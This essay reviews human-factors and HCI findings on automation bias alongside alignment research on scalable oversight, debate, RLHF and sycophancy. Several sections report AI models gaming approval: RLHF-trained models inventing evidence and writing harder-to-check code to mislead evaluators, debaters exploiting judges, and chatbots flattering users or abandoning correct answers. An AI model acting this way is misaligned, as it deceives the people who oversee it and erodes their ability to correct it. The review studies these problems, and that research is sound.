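The small average differences hid larger ones that depended on whether the AI was right. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when it was right, but made them less accurate on the beer reviews and test questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by five percentage points even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were easy to see, so people may have learned to rely on the AI less. Explanations written by one of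 the researchers did no better than automatic ones on the reviews, so poor explanations were probably not the whole problem.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One group had no AI. Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. Three others used cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for interrupting a quick judgement to encourage a more careful one. One required participants to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

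When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people under cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing raised correct answers to these questions from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI got 49% right. Cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

It also made almost no difference to overall accuracy, which was 57% compared with 56%. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, a rough calculation from these averages implies that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the questions where it was right. This suggests that people became more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

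The experiment is weak evidence for the specific advice to make people answer first. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs (answering first, waiting and clicking). People found the designs more complex than immediate explanations, and those who liked or trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that tested these designs by asking users which they preferred could well choose the one that led to the most overreliance.

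### When do people with AI beat the better of the two?

The results of single experiments depend heavily on the task, so *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

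People with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse on average than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

The averages combine two very different situations. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are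 also good at knowing when to overrule the machine. That is plausible, but the two tasks differ in other ways too.

Explanations and confidence scores, which had received much of the field's attention, made no significant difference, but the type of task did. Combinations of people and machines lost accuracy when people had to choose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to gain when they had to create something (g = 0.19), although the gain could have been due to chance.

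Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated the analysis, covering only generative AI, which includes language models. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers and extracting results. The update covers 420 papers and 1,955 effects, with almost no overlap with the old analysis, but the pattern is similar. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but both estimates are uncertain enough that it may not be.

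Only 171 of the 1,955 effects included a measurement of the AI working alone. The other 91% can show that AI helped people, but not whether people improved on the AI's own performance. Automating the analysis also adds some uncertainty, because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. Many of the systems tested were probably weaker than the best models of late 2026, since the analysis includes only papers that had already passed peer review. With stronger models, people who make the final decision may find it even harder to improve on the AI.

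Explanations did seem to help in the update, at least compared with people working alone. Results were also better when people and AI did different parts of a task, which only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had tried. Neither comparison shows what caused the better results, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Bainbridge had already warned in 1983 that giving people and machines the tasks each does best is not enough, because it ignores how their work fits together and how people will keep up their skills.

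### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 results are too pessimistic about people. They checked whether participants in the 74 papers from that analysis could learn from experience. The typical study had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no information about which answers had been right. Only 10 of the 74 included any condition with such feedback, and without it people have little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

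When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), though the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48. The positive figure comes from only 24 effects, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Bansal and colleagues' results only partly fit this pattern. Their participants had feedback on the reviews and beat the AI, but explanations gave them no significant advantage over confidence scores.

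Berger and colleagues report a related objection from Jessica Hullman and colleagues, that in many HCI experiments even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the correct response from the information available. Such experiments are poor evidence that people are biased or that better training wouldn't help. They do still show what happens when people receive advice they can't assess, which is common outside the laboratory.

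Feedback is easy to provide in an experiment with known answers, but a doctor may wait months to learn whether a prescription was right, and may never learn what would have happened otherwise. Bainbridge argued that operators develop useful knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing how well it works. About four decades later, Berger and colleagues asked researchers who study human-AI decisions to include human factors studies, and work from before 2018, in their reviews.

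## What did research on supervising stronger AI rediscover, and what did it add?

In 1983, Bainbridge called it an "impossible task" for people to judge the results of a computer that makes better decisions than they do. Alignment researchers began working on much the same task in 2018, and their best-known early papers don't cite Bainbridge. They repeated less of the older research than this suggests, because they mostly tested new remedies instead of measuring the problem again. But they overlooked findings that would have improved their experiments.

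### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the system that said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. If one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can point out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

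A short debate could in theory settle a question far too large for the judge to check. Suppose one system states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them, but can test whether any single number is prime. The system must also state how many primes lie in the lower half of the range, which determines the number in the upper half. If the total is false, the figure for at least one half is false, and the opponent picks out a false one. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds the disagreement is about a single number, which the judge checks.

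Irving and colleagues express this in the language of computational complexity. With one statement from each side, the first system can win if

∃x ∀y : H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that for question q there is a statement x that the judge H accepts whatever the reply y. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". A judge who checks a single system's answer can handle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Given perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can handle the class PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger.

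Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, and note that it treats the judge as limited but never mistaken. Human factors researchers had spent decades documenting the mistakes people make in this role. In the proposal's one formal experiment, the judge was a neural network rather than a person. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to the network, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. From six random pixels, the network identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When the two programs chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, provided the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance.

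The paper does discuss human weaknesses, including belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes. It cites psychological experiments on this bias going back to 1997, and its suggested remedies include majority votes, training and better selection of judges. But it cites nothing on automation bias, which is a different problem. In Skitka's flight simulator, students missed events that their aid failed to announce. A judge who concentrates on the points two debaters raise could likewise miss a flaw that neither mentions. Still, debate goes beyond what Bainbridge had suggested, which was practice, training and machines that fail obviously. It adds a second machine with an incentive to expose the first one's errors.

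### The call for social scientists

A year later, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that alignment researchers had to study people as well as algorithms. They expected debate to help judges above some threshold of ability reach better conclusions than they could alone. Debaters would exploit the biases of judges below that threshold, and nobody knew whether most people were above or below it.

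Language models could not yet debate well, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as both debaters and the judge. They adapted this from HCI's "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine, and cited a 1983 paper from the first CHI conference. But they left HCI and human factors out of their list of fields whose help they wanted, which ranged from experimental psychology to law. Their 58 references include work on biases, forecasting and debiasing, but none on automation bias or reliance. They apparently did not think of HCI as a source of findings about judges.

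Irving and Askell had already tried a few debates at OpenAI. In one about theoretical computer science, the judge believed the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question, which the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout. Their announcement on OpenAI's website said the company was hiring full-time social science researchers and that the two continued to meet with colleagues from CASBS, a behavioural science centre at Stanford.

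In 2020, OpenAI researchers followed with experiments in which people debated physics questions with counterintuitive answers, and identified what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and complicated that the honest one had no short rebuttal. This finding undermines the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and it did not draw on earlier work on automation.

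In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer hard questions about short stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, reported a better result on questions from the same set. Arnesen and colleagues write that Michael's team attributed the difference to three changes: the judge could not read the story at all, could question the debaters, and decided when to stop.

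Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. The models could read a text that the judge could not, and the experimenters prepared versions of each debate with the two answers in swapped positions. Both human and model judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger, and optimising the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness also helped. This was encouraging, because greater persuasiveness could have helped the debater defending the wrong answer just as much. But the debaters could help the judge simply by quoting the hidden text. When judges have had access to the same information as the debaters, debate has not consistently beaten having the judges answer without one.

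Most of these experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a person judging a consultant. So the alignment researchers' baseline is one of HCI's main subjects, AI-assisted decision-making, except that the advisers in HCI experiments are usually right more than half the time. A paper that reported only how often people believe a mistaken consultant would nearly reinvent that HCI work. These papers add the comparison with debate, and Khan and colleagues' result about stronger debaters departs even further from the older work.

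### People with an unreliable assistant

Nobody can directly test supervision of AI systems that outperform every expert, because nobody could tell whether the supervision had worked. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) therefore used sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. Participants have to work without expert help, and the experimenters score them using expert answers.

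Participants answered either specialised exam questions or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with a chat assistant and then another 100 without it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
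| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Confidence-weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model beat both the model alone and people working alone by about ten points or more, whereas in Vaccaro and colleagues' later analysis, the average combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. One possible reason is that participants could question the assistant. They asked it about each option separately, restarted the conversation to look for contradictions, and requested quotations they could find in the story. They also learned the right answer after each question. Berger and colleagues consider this feedback important, though participants' accuracy hardly improved between the first and second halves of the work.

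The sample is too small to settle much. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each task for scoring over 80% without help, because sandwiching requires participants who lack the necessary skills. But this removed the people whom an unreliable assistant was most likely to harm. The participants' combined vote was also overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, it had the highest possible confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

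Bowman and colleagues cite research on AI advice, including a survey of human-AI decision-making and Bansal and colleagues' experiment on explanations. They mention that participants' notes echo an earlier finding that people do better if they attempt a problem before seeing the AI's answer. They don't cite the classic work on automation bias, though they saw participants accept confident false claims. The paper extends earlier research, because it acknowledges the closest studies and adds free conversation with a general-purpose model.

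### Critiques written by a model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out flaws in summaries. Paid labellers then looked for flaws, either with eight of the model's critiques on screen or with none. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, including some with a deliberately hidden flaw.

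Labellers who saw the model's critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, and 73% of the unassisted labellers', so the extra critiques were not mostly invalid. But even with help, labellers missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and summaries are fairly easy to check. Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could recognise a poor answer with how well they could explain what was wrong with it. On summaries, the gap did not shrink as models grew, so a larger model might still detect flaws that it fails to point out to people.

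Saunders and colleagues cite no research on automation bias or AI advice, and their experiment may be weaker for it. Labellers with help from the model found about 50% more flaws than unaided labellers. They took about as many flaws from the model as unaided labellers found in total, so they wrote only about half as many critiques of their own. They may simply have clicked on critiques they would otherwise have typed. Or they may have stopped looking for flaws the model had not listed, which human factors researchers would call an omission error. Saunders and colleagues could have separated these explanations by counting how often labellers found the hidden flaws that the model had missed.

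This study resembles the hypothetical experiment on raters and an AI assistant used earlier to illustrate reinvention, but Saunders and colleagues asked whether critiques help, not what happens when a critique is missing. Researchers already knew that aids help people notice what the aids flag, and the students in Skitka's simulator did better overall with an aid. But that aid announced events on a gauge, while this model wrote criticism of texts, including some it had written. The paper is an independent extension of the earlier work, with a serious gap in its references.

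### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

Later papers cite work from the other field more often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) discusses research on human-AI collaboration alongside scalable oversight and mentions that the benefits of collaboration depend heavily on the task. In the other direction, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) cites Saunders and colleagues, alignment research on sycophancy, and HCI studies of reliance.

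*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the human debate experiments described here, with 507 participants. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a correct general belief and half with a false one. Each participant chose between two statements, then either read an exchange between AI debaters or consulted a single AI adviser, and then chose again. The debaters knew more than the judges but had no hidden text.

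Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = .028) but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. This supports debate, though less strongly than the two changes suggest. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. The debate group also started with lower accuracy, so it had more mistakes to correct. And 57.6% is poor accuracy on a two-way choice if the verdicts are to be used to train a model.

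Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by grouping judges and weighting their independent votes by confidence. Letting judges talk after the debate did not help. Adding a second person did not significantly reduce errors in Skitka's second experiment either, but those pairs shared a task instead of voting independently. The result from Carro and colleagues gives some support to Irving and colleagues' 2018 suggestion of using majority votes.

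Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements and more than 75,000 from language models acting as judges. The imbalance is understandable, since model judges are cheap and don't need recruiting, but the models did not behave like people. With debate, one model's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% and another's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Irving and Askell's call for human experiments therefore still applies, even though AI systems can now play the debaters.

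A second experiment found a more familiar result, overreliance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested assistance on 122 difficult questions. Seeing the model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The paper also tested giving people parts of the problem without the model's answers. This seemed to reduce overreliance, but on questions the model got right, people scored 25.1 points lower than those who saw its answers, and so apparently lower than people with no help.

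Buçinca and colleagues found much the same trade-off in 2021, when making people think before accepting advice reduced their use of good advice as well as bad. The newer paper calls the problem overreliance and relates it to scalable oversight. The basic pattern was already known, and the paper's main contribution is to show that it persists on the questions for which overseers would most want a human opinion.

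### Errors that training selects

In most of these experiments, the researchers did not change the AI system after people began judging it. RLHF adds a step in which developers use people's judgements to change the system. Irving and colleagues admitted in 2018 that training an AI to be convincing "sounds similar to training for deception". Saunders and colleagues also worried that a model might learn to produce answers whose flaws exploit human biases.

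Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this directly. They used two fairly small language models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot site. They hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which outputs came from the RLHF-trained model.

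| Change after RLHF | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that evaluators approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' mistakes | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | +18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. On the stories, they learned to select or invent supporting evidence for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people check for. With the specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time.

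Wen and colleagues found that people accepted about 65% of wrong answers. That finding alone would have looked a lot like a reinvention. Skitka's students obeyed 3.92 of six wrong instructions, also 65%, though the match means little across such different tasks. To explain why evaluators make mistakes, Wen and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 and none of the classic work. But they also found that the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Skitka's experiments have no counterpart to this rise, because it came from a change in the machine rather than in the people.

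A hypothetical example shows how this can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, ten contain obvious errors and ten contain subtle ones. Raters approve all the right answers and catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the subtle ones, so they miss nine of the 20 errors (45%). Training on their approval discourages obvious errors far more than subtle ones, and turning an obvious error into a subtle one may be easier than getting the answer right. After training, 84 answers might be right, two obviously wrong and 14 subtly wrong. Equally careful raters would then miss about 11.4 of the 16 errors (71%), so more errors would get through even though the model had become more accurate.

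In Skitka's simulator, the experimenters chose the aid's 12 failures in advance, and the failures did not change when students missed them. A faulty sensor in a real cockpit may also be hard to notice, but nobody has adjusted it thousands of times according to which faults the crew overlooked. Bainbridge warned that some automatic systems conceal a problem by compensating for it until it is out of control. But this concealment was a side effect of the design, and it did not get worse each time an operator failed to notice a problem.

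The problem of a weak judge is less original, since Bainbridge's operators had it too, but alignment researchers study a wider range of gaps in ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Selection by the judge's approval is the more important addition, because it can make supervision worse even if the gap in ability stays the same.

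Wen and colleagues don't show how large this effect is in commercial models. In the programming task, they rewarded the model only for passing the two easiest tests, because their evaluators wrote only a few simple tests. This reward predicted the evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators predicted each other's. But a developer who ran more thorough tests would select for fewer hidden errors, and evaluators with an hour for each story would presumably have caught more errors.

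Debate is partly an attempt to reverse the selection by rewarding a second system for exposing what the first one hides. The problem remains because the debaters still learn from the judge's verdicts. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Which older findings should still apply?

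Findings about attention should transfer best, because they depend on the person more than on the machine. People with several tasks and little time will probably check an AI's work less, as pilots and students did. They will probably also miss flaws that no critique or debater mentions. Telling them to be careful may help little, as in Skitka's second experiment. An experiment on critiques or debate could test these predictions by planting errors that the AI assistants don't mention.

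The arithmetic of reliance applies to any system, from cockpit aids to language models. People also still use shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Wen and colleagues' models learned to produce output that fit a very similar assumption.

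Specific error rates are much less likely to transfer. A study of how often people catch one model's mistakes may underestimate the danger from its successor, even if the successor makes fewer mistakes. Experience with one model could also mislead people about the next. An operator who has learned how a particular machine tends to fail can usually keep using that knowledge. But if raters learn to spot a model's invented quotations, and developers train the next version on their verdicts, invented quotations may become rarer while other errors remain. The raters would then be looking for the wrong errors, so developers would need to measure how many errors people catch after each round of training.

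## Which findings about human feedback and flattery were made twice?

Researchers in HCI and robotics had people train software by reacting to what it did more than a decade before RLHF, and in 1997 two HCI researchers tested whether people like flattery from a computer. Alignment researchers drew on part of the training work, mainly through the TAMER project, but their best-known paper on flattery doesn't cite the 1997 experiment. Both groups found some of the same things about people, but alignment researchers also studied machines that learn from approval, which the 1997 experiment did not cover.

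### Teaching machines before RLHF

In ordinary machine learning, users dealt with a system through specialists. They supplied data, answered questions about their field and waited. Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) proposed a much faster cycle, in which users train a classifier, look at its output and correct it themselves. Their example was Crayons, a tool for designing camera-controlled interfaces. Their paper *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* describes how designers train Crayons by painting on images. Fails and Olsen had to modify standard learning algorithms to make it respond quickly enough.

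In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) of the MIT Media Lab treated teaching a machine as a partnership in which the learner should show the teacher what is going on inside it. They built a video game, Sophie's Kitchen, to study how people teach. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) describe an experiment in which 18 people taught a virtual robot to bake a cake. The participants could not tell the robot what to do. They could only send it a reward between −1 and 1 and click on an object to show what the reward was about. The robot used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats a reward as an evaluation of what the robot has just done.

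All but one participant succeeded, but many used rewards to guide the robot rather than to judge what it had done. Fifteen people rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint to pick it up. On average, 70% of a person's rewards were positive, and most people were already generous in the first quarter of the session, before the robot was doing much right. They also gave more feedback as they came to believe it worked, although the algorithm would have learned more from early feedback.

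This was a small study of a toy task, and people may have been generous because the robot did not visibly react to negative rewards and so seemed to be ignoring them. Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article, which MacQuarrie (2012) summarises, adds experiments that support this explanation. When the robot could undo an unwanted action, people felt less ignored and the robot learned faster. Giving people a separate way to send hints reduced the number of actions the robot needed by 39%.

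Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, changed the algorithm instead of the game. Their system, TAMER, learns to predict how much reward a person would give for each action, and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. It doesn't plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed that the person had already considered the long-term consequences. People with no special training taught it two tasks. RLHF also fits a model to people's judgements and then optimises against the model, so TAMER is a fairly close ancestor.

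### What did the RLHF papers take from this work?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to much harder tasks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip, usually in three to five seconds. The researchers themselves taught a simulated robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons.

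Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that others had considered the basic approach and say their contribution was to scale it up. They cite the 2009 TAMER paper, Knox's doctoral thesis, a later paper by Knox and Stone from the Intelligent User Interfaces conference, and a CHI paper about a website where people jointly evolve pictures. But they don't cite Fails and Olsen, Thomaz and Breazeal, or *Power to the People*, a 2014 review of interactive machine learning by Saleema Amershi and colleagues.

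The missing papers would not have been hard to find. After finishing his thesis on TAMER, Knox joined Breazeal's group at MIT, according to Robohub's *Brad Knox*. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) presented TAMER in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*. Fails and Olsen's paper was not obscure, since it now has 509 citations in the Scopus database.

Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trace the method to Christiano and colleagues' work on robots and Atari games, and their discussion of related research mentions neither TAMER nor the other three works. It's normal to cite only the closest predecessor, but a reader who learned the history of RLHF from this paper would think it began in 2017.

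Omitting Sophie's Kitchen probably did little harm at first, because comparisons avoid two of the problems that Thomaz and colleagues had found. A generous rater might add a point to every clip's score, but this doesn't change the difference between two clips. A rater who watches finished clips also can't use a reward to hint at the next action. Christiano and colleagues, however, chose comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

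In a driving game, the agent earned points by overtaking other cars, but raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. This made the game easier to learn, and the agent beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score. Participants in Sophie's Kitchen had also rewarded steps towards a goal, though they gave the reward before the agent took the step.

Christiano and colleagues also found that they had to keep collecting judgements throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Fails and Olsen had likewise built their method around repeated correction. The 2017 paper credits its closest predecessors and achieves far more than they did, so these overlaps don't make it a reinvention.

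### What happens when raters disagree?

Christiano and colleagues predicted people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It is the standard RLHF formula, which turns a difference in reward into the chance that a person prefers A to B. The same formula also works in reverse. If A wins a share p of the comparisons, the fitted difference is

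r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose half the raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and the other half prefer it only 30% of the time. If both halves make equally many comparisons, A wins 60% of them, and a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons gives A a reward ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B's. Separate models would give differences of 2.20 for the first half and −0.85 for the second. The pooled model hides the second half's usual preference for B. It would also give 0.41 if every rater preferred A 60% of the time, so it can't distinguish a sharp division from a mild preference that everyone shares.

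The result also depends on which raters the developer hires. If a share s of the raters comes from the group that likes A, raters choose A in 0.3 + 0.6s of the comparisons, which is more than half whenever s is above one third. That group could be outnumbered nearly two to one and still determine which answer the model learns to give.

Christiano and colleagues treated some disagreement as error. They assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time, because people make occasional mistakes even when the choice is easy. In the example, this assumption raises the fitted difference from 0.41 to 0.45, because some of the votes for B now count as random choices. They also suggested that inconsistency between contractors might help explain why human feedback sometimes worked less well than simulated feedback.

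This is reasonable for backflips, because most people can agree on what a good one looks like, but much less reasonable for advice about a divorce. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses the same model and warns that ignoring raters' systematic biases could lead to poor estimates of what those raters want.

Ouyang and colleagues relied on about 40 contractors and acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people" rather than with human values in general. Contractors who had not helped to train InstructGPT preferred its answers to GPT-3's about as often as those who had. But the two groups could have similar averages even if people within each group disagreed deeply. Ouyang and colleagues left cases where people disagree about the right behaviour to later research.

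HCI researchers were working on such cases at the same time. At CHI in 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues presented "jury learning", in which a model predicts how each individual rater would judge something, and the developer decides which kinds of people sit on the jury. With six jurors from each group in the example, the expected vote is 7.2 to 4.8 for A, and the developer can see that 4.2 of the 4.8 votes for B come from one group. The developer must still decide who belongs on the jury, but has to do so openly instead of leaving it to whoever was available for hire.

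Alignment researchers soon took up the question too. In 2022 Michiel Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to find agreement among people with diverse preferences. The 2024 PRISM dataset contains individualised feedback for studying differences between people and cultures. Bakker's work and jury learning appeared in the same year, so the overlap probably reflects parallel discovery rather than neglect.

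### Flattery from a computer

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received praise they believed was sincere, some received flattery they knew was unrelated to their performance, and the rest received neutral feedback. Compared with people who got neutral feedback, the flattered participants felt better, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the computer. They responded much like the people who received sincere praise.

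Each group had only about 14 people, so a difference between two groups had to be roughly 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people like flattery from a computer, but weak evidence that they like it as much as sincere praise. Fogg and Nass also concluded that flattery from computers has the same general effects as flattery from people, but their experiment had no human flatterer, and they relied on earlier psychological research for the comparison.

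Other researchers disputed the broader theory that people treat computers like people. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, tested it with a structured text conversation and found that people behaved differently with a computer than with a person.

### Does training on approval produce sycophancy?

Fogg and Nass decided when their computer would flatter people, whereas Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied flattery that nobody had deliberately programmed. They tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five gave warmer feedback on a text if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. The chatbots often abandoned correct answers when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and one of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users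 credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the chatbots often repeated the error, even though they could identify the real author.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the data that Anthropic used for RLHF. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or agreed with the user. They predicted people's choices with what is in effect the Bradley-Terry model, with a weighted sum of the features in place of the difference in reward. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. However, people also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

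A small preference can still become a strong habit. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and people choose that one 56% of the time. The difference in reward is ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. In theory, training to maximise this reward, with a penalty of strength β for changing the model, has the following effect:

new odds = old odds × e^(0.24/β).

If the model originally gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of the agreeable answer become about 11 to 1, so the model gives it 92% of the time. Fogg and Nass's computer had no such mechanism, so participants' enjoyment of its flattery did not make it flatter the next person more.

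The effect of training was less clear. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during RLHF on Claude 2, but two kinds decreased when Sharma and colleagues instead generated many answers and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. The model was already sycophantic before RLHF began.

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment on people. They showed crowdworkers two replies to someone who held a false belief, one that corrected the belief and one that argued for it convincingly. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the falsehood was harder to recognise. Because they didn't hold the belief themselves, neither reply flattered them, so the experiment didn't test whether people like flattery. Its result has more in common with the research on how RLHF-trained models misled evaluators than with Fogg and Nass's work.

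Later studies cast doubt on RLHF as the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three small open models through each stage of training and measured sycophancy in three ways. After learning from example answers but before preference training, the models already had sycophancy scores at least 92% as high as their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

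These results may not apply to commercial chatbots. The three models had three to eight billion parameters, and their developers trained them directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the separate reward model used in RLHF. Raters' preferences could also have influenced the models before that training. If developers use an existing chatbot to write the example answers, a new model can pick up that chatbot's sycophancy without any preference training of its own. Even so, Yang and colleagues' findings make it harder to blame raters alone, because developers choose the examples.

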